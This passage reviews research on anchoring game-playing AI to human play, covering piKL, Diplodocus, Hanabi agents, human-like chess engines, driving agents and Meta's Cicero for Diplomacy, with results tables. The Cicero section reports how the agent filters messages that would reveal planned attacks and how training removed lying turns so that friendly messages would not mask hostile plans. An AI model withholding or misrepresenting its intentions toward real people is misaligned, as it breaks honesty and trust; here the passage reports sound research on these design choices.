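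Designers arrived at this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the policy it produces approximately maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where |*A*| is the number of legal moves. Once *N* is large, the anchor strength falls roughly as 1/√*N*, so a longer search relies more on its own estimates and less on τ. A larger *c* has the opposite effect.

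piKL reverses the order of the two policies in the divergence used in tree search. The penalty in tree search becomes infinite if the program rules out a move that people play, whereas in piKL it becomes infinite if the agent plays a move that people never play. Jacob and colleagues chose the piKL form because it made the theory and the programming easier, and they did not find the choice critical to the results.

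In programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, τ comes from self-play, so the penalty only guides the search. If τ comes from human games instead, the same algorithm keeps the program close to human play.

### Results in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues added tree search with 50 simulations per move to Maia1900 and to a Go network trained on professional games. They measured how often the program's top choice matched the move a person had played. They also played 1,000 games at each setting between the program with search and the same network without it.

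| Constant *c* | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: wins against no search | Go: moves predicted | Go: wins against no search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Over most of this range, search made the programs much stronger and slightly better at predicting people. The best setting for prediction was *c* = 2, where the gain in chess was 1.1 percentage points. Below *c* = 2, the programs kept getting stronger but became less human-like. Earlier work on Maia found that adding tree search made predictions worse, but that work used the settings of a standard chess engine.

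The pattern of the gains suggests that search reproduced some of the calculation people do. For players rated 1900 to 1999, the best setting added about 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move. It added only 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, who presumably calculate less. Search improved the whole distribution of predicted moves as well as the top choice. None of these programs played against people, so the claim that search could close the gap between Maia1900 and the players it imitates was still an inference.

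### Results in Diplomacy and Hanabi

For no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues measured prediction accuracy on 226 human games. They also played one copy of piKL-HedgeBot against six copies of its own imitation policy. With seven players, an even share is 14.3%.

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 21.1%, which the paper describes as a 1.4-fold improvement. At λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for unpenalised Hedge, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate than Hedge's. A small penalty therefore improved both score and accuracy, although one might expect any penalty to lower the score. This is probably because the simulated opponents are also tied to the imitation policy and the real opponents in this test were imitation policies, so the search anticipated them better.

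A mixed pool of eight agents makes a harder test. It contained five older agents, the imitation policy, piKL-HedgeBot and RMBot, a version of the same agent that searches by regret matching without a penalty. Each game filled its seven seats at random from the pool. Jacob and colleagues repeated this with a different anchor strength each time, so RMBot has a separate score for every row:

| Anchor strength λ | Against six imitation policies | In the mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
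|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| 0 (Hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

At λ = 0.001, piKL-HedgeBot scored 32.9% and RMBot scored 31.3%. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points and piKL-HedgeBot's is the best of five anchor strengths. The firmer conclusion is that a light penalty did not reduce the score against varied opponents. A heavy penalty reduced it sharply, since the agent that predicted people best scored less than half as much as RMBot. No single value of λ was best for both prediction and play, and the later agent Diplodocus draws λ from a distribution instead of fixing it.

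Unlike in chess and Go, search never clearly predicted people better than the imitation policy did. All the opponents were again programs.

Hanabi shows more clearly that an imitation policy can play worse than the people it imitates. Jacob and colleagues trained one on 235,954 two-player games in which people had averaged 15.9 points out of 25. Two copies that sampled their moves from this policy averaged only 8.8. Adding penalised search with λ = 10 raised the score to 15.2 and predicted people's moves about as accurately as the imitation policy, which predicted 63.6% of them. Search without a penalty predicted only 25.3%. Because λ is measured in units of score, its value here can't be compared directly with those for Diplomacy, where a game is worth up to 1 point instead of 25.

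Part of the weakness came from drawing moves at random, which occasionally produces blunders. When the agents always chose their most likely move, the imitation policy averaged 19.7 and the version with search averaged 22.0. In every case the partner was another copy of the program, so these scores don't show how the agent would do with a human partner.

### Human-like chess since 2024

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program tested directly with people. Allie learned its policy and value function from 91 million human games. It also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and it searches for longer where a person would, averaging 50 simulations. Search raised the share of human moves it predicted only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the benefit appeared among players rated 2300 and above.

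The effect on playing strength was far larger. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie and Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. Without search, Allie's performance differed from its opponents' ratings by 127 Elo points on average. Searching with a fixed 50 simulations per move reduced the gap to 80 points, and variable search reduced it to 49. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and 2528 with variable search. This supports Jacob and colleagues' inference that search can bring an imitation policy to the level of strong players. Players still complained of blunders late in the game.

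For predicting human moves, better imitation has since achieved more than search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on Allie's test positions without search and with less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie. Much of its advantage comes from a network design suited to the geometry of the board.

Search still helps to predict the very strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely. A small network, trained on human games, learns how far to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on those evaluations. Unlike piKL, the method has no fixed penalty, and its aim is to predict moves, not to win. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, but the improvement was slight between 2500 and 2800.

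Carlson also trained a version on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations. It improved very little on Maia-3, so the gain in the top group does seem to come from search, though that group contained only 105 players. In Go, search improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. The gain was about the same for professional games from 2014–15 as for those from 2025, so it can't be due entirely to professionals learning from engines.

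Adding search can also make a model much worse at predicting a player's moves. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tuned Maia-2, an earlier model, to imitate 16 leading players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. It predicted 45.5% of their moves without search, but only 26.3% with a tree search of 100 simulations. Yet search brought the model closer to each player on a measure that compares the overall pattern of moves rather than individual moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that part of this improvement may only reflect smoothing by the search and the measure.

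A weak anchor doesn't obviously explain the drop in accuracy. Their settings imply a λ of about 0.15 if one leaves |*A*| out of Grill and colleagues' formula, as Jacob and colleagues do for short searches. That is close to the λ of 0.14 at *c* = 1 in Jacob and colleagues' chess test, where search still improved predictions. The cause may be the value function or the way the search scores untried moves. Programs differ in how they score these moves, and Jacob and colleagues warn that this choice can change the results even of a long search.

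## Diplodocus: self-play training with a fixed human anchor

piKL-HedgeBot searches close to human play, but its value function comes from human games, so it rates positions by how they turned out for ordinary players. Self-play can teach an agent better values, though without an anchor it drifts towards conventions that people don't share. In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues combined the two by running penalised search inside self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, came first in a no-press Diplomacy tournament against people.

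### A population of player types

piKL has a single anchor strength λ, but no single value describes everyone at a table. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced it with a probability distribution and called the new algorithm DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of the search, every simulated player draws a λ and then an action from the piKL policy for that λ. A player who draws 0.1 acts much like the imitation policy. One who draws 0.0001 almost ignores it and goes for the highest expected score.

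The paper gives two interpretations of the distribution over λ. The first treats each λ as a type of player, so the distribution expresses uncertainty about who is playing. The second is about how often people make large mistakes. With a single λ, the probability of an action falls exponentially with the value it loses, which makes serious blunders almost impossible. Mixing several values of λ makes the probability fall more slowly, so serious blunders are more likely.

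For example, suppose Germany has a good action and a bad one, people choose them equally often, and the bad one lowers the expected score by 0.1. If λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, Germany chooses the bad action 6.7% of the time. A single λ of 0.038 gives the same figure. But if the bad action lowers the expected score by 0.3, Germany chooses it 0.04% of the time with the single λ and 1.2% of the time with the mixture, about 30 times as often.

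The agent doesn't have to play like the people it models. During the search it draws its own λ from the same distribution as everyone else, because the other players don't know what type it is. It then chooses its actual move with a fixed low λ. Separating the two settings lets the method move between several familiar kinds of policy:

| λ of the modelled players | λ of the agent's own move | Resulting policy |
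|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to the imitation policy |
| Zero | Zero | Approximate equilibrium |
| Mixed | Low | Diplodocus |

The original piKL gives every player the same λ, so it can only move between imitation and equilibrium. A best response to the imitation policy assumes that the other players blunder as often as that policy does, while an equilibrium assumes that they have no human habits. Diplodocus plans for opponents between these extremes.

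Bakhtin and colleagues prove that DiL-piKL converges in two-player zero-sum games to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. For seven players they prove only that each type has low regret, so the evidence for the method in Diplomacy comes from experiments.

### The training loop

The full training method is called RL-DiL-piKL. Its anchor policy comes from about 46,000 games on the site webDiplomacy, using only the actions of the higher-rated half of players, and it stays fixed throughout training. The value and proposal networks also start from networks trained on human games, but self-play then changes them. Self-play follows the same loop as DORA's, with these changes to each turn:

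1. DiL-piKL replaces regret matching. It runs for 256 rounds, and the fixed anchor determines the penalties.
2. The program draws a λ from the distribution and usually plays an action from the matching policy.
3. The proposal network learns to predict the policy for a randomly chosen λ.

Because λ varies in this way, the proposal network learns to suggest both ordinary human actions and stronger ones, and the value network learns from positions that either kind of play can reach. The team found that this gave enough variety for them to drop DORA's separate search for missed actions.

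There are two versions of Diplodocus, and they differ only in training. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In actual games, both search one turn ahead with the same λ values:

| Stage of play | λ values for the modelled players | λ for the agent's own move |
|---|---|---:|
| First turn | 0.01, 0.032, 0.1, 0.32 | 0.01 |
| All later turns | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.0001 |

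The higher λ values on the first turn make the agent's openings more varied and more like those people play. After that, the anchor hardly restrains the agent's own choice. In the earlier example, France ordered its unusual convoy 99% of the time at λ = 0.01, and a λ of 0.0001 makes the anchor a hundred times weaker. Human play still affects Diplodocus through the candidate actions, its models of the other players and the values it learned in training.

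### Results against other programs

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested each agent in a pool with eight baseline programs, filling the seven seats at random for 1,000 games. The pool included BRBot, an approximate best response to the imitation policy. BRBot trained the same way as Diplodocus, except that one player in each game had a λ of zero and the other six had an effectively infinite λ.

| Agent | Score in the pool |
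|---|---:|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU, retrained | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| HumanDNVI, retrained | 15% |
| HedgeBot, retrained | 14% |
| DORA, retrained | 13% |

Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so chance can't explain the lead. HumanDNVI is like HumanDNVI-NPU, except that self-play also updates the proposal network used during training. HedgeBot uses unpenalised search with networks trained on human games. Three older agents scored between 6% and 9%, but they had different network designs, so their scores are weaker evidence about the training method.

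The choice of opponents probably helped Diplodocus. Five of the eight baselines used DiL-piKL, so they behaved much as Diplodocus's search assumes. All eight relied on human data in some way, which put DORA at a disadvantage. Games against these opponents measure how well an agent plays with human-like programs, and people may be less predictable.

The team also followed several agents through training, using the same search for each at test time. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot and how often its networks predicted people's orders in about 630 games kept out of the training data. DORA and HumanDNVI moved away from human play and did far worse than Diplodocus-High on both measures. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while still predicting people well. HumanDNVI also started from human-trained networks, so starting close to human play is evidently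 not enough to prevent drift.

### The 2022 human tournament

In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 no-press games. Each game had one agent and six people, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They had five minutes per turn. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion.

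An Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the power a player was assigned, ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games:

| Agent | Average score | Elo | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | −20 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. An even share was 14.3%, so both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than the average player. Two people had higher average scores, but one played two games and the other only one.

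The ranking among the best players is much less certain. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points, and the person in fifth averaged 22% over 57 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best people, and that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate it from BRBot. Diplodocus-High and BRBot differ by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. They conclude only that Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group. DORA trails Diplodocus-High more clearly, by 14 points with a standard error of 5.

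The contractor running the tournament also ended too many of the first 80 or so games between the game years 1909 and 1911. Each game was supposed to have a 20% chance of stopping each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913, so that nobody could plan for a known last turn. Everyone in a game played under the same faulty schedule, and it isn't obvious whom it favoured. The agents had trained under the intended rule, which people had only read about.

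Anonymity prevented people from ganging up on the program, but it also kept players from learning one another's styles and using them to decide whom to trust, as they do in ordinary Diplomacy. The tournament therefore couldn't show whether people would keep cooperating with Diplodocus once they knew how it played.

### What three experts thought

Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each received seven games per agent, one for each power, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They did not agree on which version:

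| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Low | High | Low |
| Most human-like | High | High | Low |
| Best to cooperate with | Low | High | Low |

They disagreed sharply about individual agents as well. The first expert called Diplodocus-Low's play "exceptional", while the second called it "very weak" and thought it gave up sound positions for dubious ventures. The first found Diplodocus-High tactically excellent but mostly out for itself, and would least like to work with it. The third thought it cooperated well but kept pursuing its preferred alliance after the other player had declined. With only seven games per agent, some of this disagreement may reflect different games. The experts could also see who did well, so their judgements aren't fully independent of the scores.

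Their criticisms of the other agents were more consistent. All three faulted DORA for picking fights or attacking its allies, and the first noticed that it did not account for vindictiveness. BRBot often tried to cooperate, but many of its offers of support made no sense, and some suggested it was willing to lose its own centres.

A co-author of Meta's paper on Cicero, commenting on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, said that another expert had ranked Diplodocus among the five best no-press players. The report is secondhand and comes from someone with a stake in the work, but it is consistent with the tournament result.

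### Testing the two explanations

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for the success. First, Diplodocus models a population of players, which avoids both expecting too many blunders and exploiting quirks of the imitation policy. Second, self-play with these players produces a better value function, because it covers positions that strong, human-like play reaches and assumes sensible play afterwards.

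Their example of the second point is the stalemate line, a defensive position that players can hold indefinitely if they write the right orders every turn. If an imitation policy gets those orders wrong 5% of the time, the line has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 turns. A value function trained on such games will therefore rate the defenders' position as poor, even though it is safe if they make no mistakes.

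BRBot's lower score supports both explanations but doesn't distinguish between them, because BRBot models every opponent as the imitation policy and also learns its values from games in which those opponents keep blundering.

The team also tested search alone, which is more informative. Using DiL-piKL during play did little or no better than ordinary Hedge when the networks were trained only on human games, but it brought a large improvement when they were trained through RL-DiL-piKL. Modelling a mixed population during play is therefore not enough, and the training must account for much of the gain. But that training changes both the proposal network and the value function, and it also relies on the mixed population.

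HumanDNVI-NPU, whose values come from self-play, scored 20% in the pool, against 14% for HedgeBot, whose values come from human games. Better values may therefore explain part of Diplodocus's advantage even without a penalty, although HumanDNVI-NPU and HedgeBot also differ in their search algorithms and in the proposals they use at play time.

The most useful missing comparison is with a Diplodocus trained with one fixed λ. Bakhtin and colleagues say that drawing λ from a distribution worked better in practice, but neither the pool results nor the tournament includes a score for a fixed-λ agent. The similar results of Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High show that the exact mixture isn't critical. The team also didn't report how accurately the value function rates stalemate lines. One expert noticed that BRBot missed obvious defences when it had few units, and another admired how Diplodocus-Low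 recovered from losing positions. Both remarks fit the second explanation, but they come from a handful of games.

Comparing Diplodocus with DORA doesn't isolate the anchor's effect either, because DORA also started from random networks, used a different search algorithm and explored differently. HumanDNVI is a closer comparison because it also started from human-trained networks, and its low score makes it likely that the lasting penalty matters. The evidence is good for the combined method but weaker for each of its parts.

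### Human-regularised learning in Hanabi

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied similar ideas to two-player Hanabi and tested the result with people. Its method, piKL3, has three stages and starts from an imitation policy trained on about 240,000 games. In the first stage, penalised search with λ values around 1, 2, 5 and 10 generated 250,000 new games. The imitation policy remained the anchor for the search, which kept play close to human conventions. A second network then learned from the new games to imitate players of different strengths.

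The second stage trained a best response to this model of people. When the learning algorithm estimates what will follow a move, it assumes that the agent's next action is the one that maximises

$$Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected final score and τ is the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, an action that people choose 1% of the time must be worth 0.42 points more than one they choose 70% of the time. This discourages the agent from adopting a strange move that merely exploits a flaw in the model of its partner. In the third stage, the agent also searches during play, staying close to its trained policy unless the search finds a serious mistake.

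In the first trial, 56 people each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a plain best response to the imitation policy. Scores are out of 25:

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

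The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the difference between the two agents isn't significant. Both agents averaged higher than the human experts, so that result can't be attributed to human-regularised training. Experts did far better with one another than with either agent, probably because they shared a few well-known conventions.

Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games each. Teams with piKL3 averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, while teams with the plain best response averaged 21.2 over 111 games (p = 0.097). The piKL3 teams achieved a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 23% for the others (p = 0.058). These results suggest that piKL3 has an advantage but don't establish it. The team lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, so the trials don't show which of them helped.

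### How much human data an anchor needs

The method also needs enough data to train a useful anchor. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) used anchored self-play to build artificial Hanabi partners from more than 100,000 two-player games. When paired with copies of themselves, the imitation policies scored zero in 11% to 18% of games. Anchored training reduced this to 0.1% or less, but accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 3 percentage points for one agent and 8 for the other. Training from the same starting point without the anchor penalty produced agents that were weak, incompatible with human play or both.

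The team then gave several methods only 1,858 two-player games and tested them with these artificial partners, not with people. Anchored self-play scored 12.8, below both a plain best response to an imitation policy (19.4) and an off-belief agent that used no human data (21.0). The imitation policy trained on this small set scored only 2.1, so the penalty may have kept the anchored agent close to a very poor policy.

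Driving seems to need much less human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained simulated drivers with 20 billion steps of self-play and an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) described an earlier version of this approach that used only 140 million steps. In replays of real traffic, the new anchor reduced the rate of collisions caused by the agent from 2.1% to 0.7% but raised the rate of leaving the road from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the share of fully successful drives stayed at about 97%. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the agent, so this is a limited test of coordination.

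*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested human-informed training without an anchor penalty. It paired 62 students with artificial partners in a game about herding cattle. Agents trained beside a simple model of human choices coordinated more like human pairs than self-play agents did, and the simple model itself came closest. That result is not very surprising, since the researchers derived the model's rules from people playing a similar task and judged the agents by their resemblance to human pairs. It does show that a few hand-written rules can match human coordination more closely than a learned policy, at least when the only decision is which animal to chase next.

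## Cicero: adding negotiation in natural language

Diplodocus plays without messages, so it can't propose an alliance or answer a threat in words. In full-press Diplomacy, an agent has to infer other players' plans from its conversations and write messages that help its own plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, which combines a language model with planning similar to Diplodocus's.

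Self-play alone is even less suitable for negotiation in natural language than for the game without messages, because agents that learn to talk by training with one another can succeed at a task while using language that no person understands. The team therefore trained Cicero's language model on human conversations. The site webDiplomacy supplied 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in all.

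The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on internet text. The team trained it further to predict a player's next message from the board, recent orders, the player's conversations and the player's rating on a five-point scale. During games they set the rating to five so that the model would imitate the better players. But a model that only imitates will write what people usually write in such a position, even if it doesn't fit the agent's plan. Cicero therefore plans its moves before it writes a message.

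### From conversation to orders

Cicero revises its plan as messages come in. Each revision has four steps:

1. An imitation policy predicts every player's orders from the board, recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. This is the anchor policy. Cicero draws candidate actions from it and from a second policy that self-play has improved, and keeps 35 for each player.
2. Cicero takes the other six players one at a time. For each, it runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL, the search algorithm from Diplodocus, between itself and that player alone. The self-play policy supplies orders for the remaining five. This produces a separate prediction for each player.
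3. It draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the six predictions and weights them to reflect likely coordination among the other players.
4. It chooses the action that does best against the weighted combinations, with a small penalty for actions that are unlikely under the anchor policy.

The second step is run on pairs of players because conversations are private. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Cicero, playing Italy, discussing a move to Venice with Austria. France hasn't seen these messages and can't react to them, but a search over all seven players at once would treat them as common knowledge.

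Separate predictions create a new problem, which the third step addresses. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero, playing another power, doesn't know which. If it predicts each player separately and gives both provinces a 50% chance, Germany's support will go to the wrong place in half of the combinations. Cicero corrects this by giving each combination *a* the weight

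$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

where π_RL is the self-play policy. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the players chose independently. If the two players' orders match 90% of the time under the self-play policy, each matching pair has a probability of 45% instead of 25%, so its weight is 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.2. After weighting, the orders match in 90% of the combinations.

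Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of a message with a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England. Both would benefit from stopping, and Cicero has just proposed it. They show Cicero's plan after three possible replies:

| England's reply | Cicero's plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | Predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, withdraws the fleet and begins moving its armies away from the coast |
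| Refuses, because it can't trust Cicero | Predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, sends the fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable |

Cicero has no separate component for detecting lies. A message changes the anchor policies, and the search then accounts for whether each player would gain by departing from them. In the third case, England's message makes it more likely that a person in Cicero's place would leave Kiel and Holland, but the search rejects that move because its expected score is low. The team chose this one position to explain the method, so it doesn't show how often Cicero judges a proposal correctly.

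A pure imitation policy is much easier to fool. In another example, the policy gives England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England never agreed to do, and the policy now puts the chance of a convoy to Belgium at 85%. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the policy has learned to treat thanks as a sign of an agreement. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes the same weakness with a player who pretends that Cicero has promised to leave Paris.

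The fourth step protects Cicero from this trick. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$u(a, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where *u* is the expected score against the predicted play of the others, τ is the anchor policy and λ is 0.003. Suppose that after Russia's message the anchor gives Belgium 85% and Norway 5%. The difference in the second term is 0.003 × log 17, or 0.0085. Cicero will still go to Norway if that raises its expected score by more than 0.85 percentage points.

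This λ is 30 times the value Diplodocus used for its own moves after the first turn, so Cicero stays closer to what a person would do after the same conversation. When Cicero predicts other players, it draws λ from six settings between 0.001 and 0.3, before some adjustments for the position. Most of these settings are higher than 0.003. The anchor also matters more when Cicero's choices make no difference to its score. A member of the team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, explained that when Cicero is certain to lose, it plays as people do, which may include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

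### Intents

Cicero turns its plan into messages by giving the language model an intent, meaning the planned actions of the sender and the recipient. A message's intent is the set of actions the two players would most likely take if they said nothing more to each other. It covers the current turn and a short period afterwards.

In one example from the paper, Cicero plays England. When the intent includes a convoy to Belgium with French support, the language model generates a request for that support. When the intent is to move to Norway and help France take Belgium, it generates an offer of support instead. The planner has already determined which moves are legal and sensible, so the language model doesn't have to.

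Training a model to follow intents requires messages paired with their intents, but webDiplomacy's records contain only messages and orders. Labeling each message with the orders the two players went on to give would be simplest, but this fails if the sender was lying or a later message changed the plan.

The team instead trained an intent model to predict orders from the board and the conversation. They ran it on every message in the data, showing it the conversation only up to that point so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the label. They also added artificial messages to the end of the conversation, in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders, so that the model would predict orders as if the two had reached an agreement.

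To deal with lies, the team trained the intent model only on turns that seemed truthful. Suppose Germany promises to support France into Burgundy and then attacks France. An intent model trained on many such turns would learn to label some friendly messages with hostile intents. A language model trained on those labels could then learn to write friendly messages when Cicero planned to attack.

Nobody had marked the lies in 40,408 games, so the team estimated them from the complaints that a betrayal would be likely to provoke. They used an earlier dialogue model to compute a lie score for each turn:

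$$L = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here *M* is a set of messages such as "you lied to me last turn", *s*ₜ₊₁ is the position at the start of the next turn, and *D*ₜ is the dialogue from the turn before. The formula adds the probabilities that player *i* would send each of these complaints to player *j*, then takes the highest total among all pairs of players. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. A lie would probably remain in the data if the victim had no reason to complain about it.

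Brown and colleagues tested the labels on 194 messages for which they had written down the matching orders by hand. The table shows how often the model's predictions contained those orders as they added each improvement:

| Intent model | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---:|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Starting from a model trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| Adding the artificial agreement messages | 93% |
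| Training only on seemingly truthful turns | 97% |

The last improvement, of four points, amounts to about eight messages. The test measures how well the labels match the messages' content, so it doesn't directly show how many lies the filter removed.

During a game, Cicero's half of the intent for the current turn is the action it has just chosen. For the recipient, it considers actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the top action, both in its prediction of that player and in a model of what people would discuss at that point. Cicero picks the one that is best for itself. Suppose Italy may either hold its position, which gives Cicero an expected score of 20%, or support Cicero's attack, which raises that score to 23%. If both actions are likely enough, the intent will contain the support, and Cicero will probably ask for it. An imitation model fills in the later turns.

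Giving the language model Cicero's real plan makes its messages more honest and easier to coordinate with, though Cicero may still withhold details or change its plan later. When the plan is hostile, this causes trouble because the model might tell the victim where the attack is coming. The model also has few examples of honest messages with hostile intent to learn from, because people about to attack someone rarely say so.

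Cicero must also decide whether to send a message at all. The top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a model that copied average behaviour would send too few. The team added rules that made Cicero try to contact everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years, and later whenever its plan involved cooperating with someone.

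### Filtering the messages

Even when given an intent, the language model makes mistakes. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later told Italy that it didn't like the idea. The team used several filters to catch messages with errors before Cicero sent them.

The largest filter detects nonsensical messages. The team made faulty versions of human messages by swapping place names, changing numbers, or having a weaker model rewrite parts of them without access to the board state. They trained 16 classifiers to distinguish the faulty messages from the real ones, and Cicero discards a message if any classifier's score passes its threshold. On 362 messages that experts had judged, the filter caught 83% of the 96 nonsensical ones. It rejected 53% of the messages that the model generated in league and tournament play.

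A second filter checks whether a message fits Cicero's intended action. It estimates the probability of that action given the conversation, with and without the new message, and rejects the message if it lowers the probability too much. In a test on 1,013 messages, only 20 contradicted the intended action. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%). Most of the messages it rejected therefore did not contradict the intended action, although an expert who reviewed five games thought that many of them were vague or poor and that the conversations were better without them.

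The value filter screens out messages that reveal too much. Cicero generates eight candidate messages and, for each, predicts how the recipient would play after reading it. The message's value is the expected score of Cicero's planned action against that play. If Cicero intends to attack Holland, a message that mentions the attack will make a German defence more likely and so receive a low value. When the values differ enough, Cicero drops the worst three and picks one of the others at random. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. Experts compared kept and rejected messages in 127 situations and, where they had a preference, chose the kept message 62% of the time.

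Simpler rules block insults, repetition and references to things the model can't know about, such as a previous game. All this required so much computing that generating a message took 10 to 30 seconds of a five-minute turn, even with a separate machine for each recipient.

### Self-play without conversations

Cicero needs a value function to compare positions. Human games provide only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is a very noisy estimate of the value of a position halfway through the game. Self-play can provide far more games, but generating their conversations would take an enormous amount of computation.

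The team found a way to represent the effects of talk without simulating any. In human games, allies' orders tend to match because the players have discussed them. A policy trained to predict the orders of all seven players together learns these correlations, even if it never sees a message. The team used this joint policy as the anchor for a version of piKL called CoShar piKL (Correlated and Shared piKL). Ordinary piKL adjusts each player's policy separately. CoShar piKL adjusts the probability of a whole combination of actions:

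$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here *a* is a combination of actions with one action per player, τ(*a*) is the probability of that combination in the joint anchor policy, and *Q*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected score.

In a hypothetical example, two allies must attack the same city. In human games, they both choose Munich 45% of the time, both choose Berlin 45% of the time, and choose different cities 10% of the time. Munich is worth 0.03 more to each of them, and λ is 0.03, the value the team used in training. With the joint anchor, they both attack Munich 82% of the time, both attack Berlin 11% of the time, and choose different cities 7% of the time. With separate anchors, each ally starts at 50% for each city and ends up choosing Munich 73% of the time, so they choose different cities 39% of the time. The joint anchor lets self-play find better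 moves without losing the coordination that people achieve by talking.

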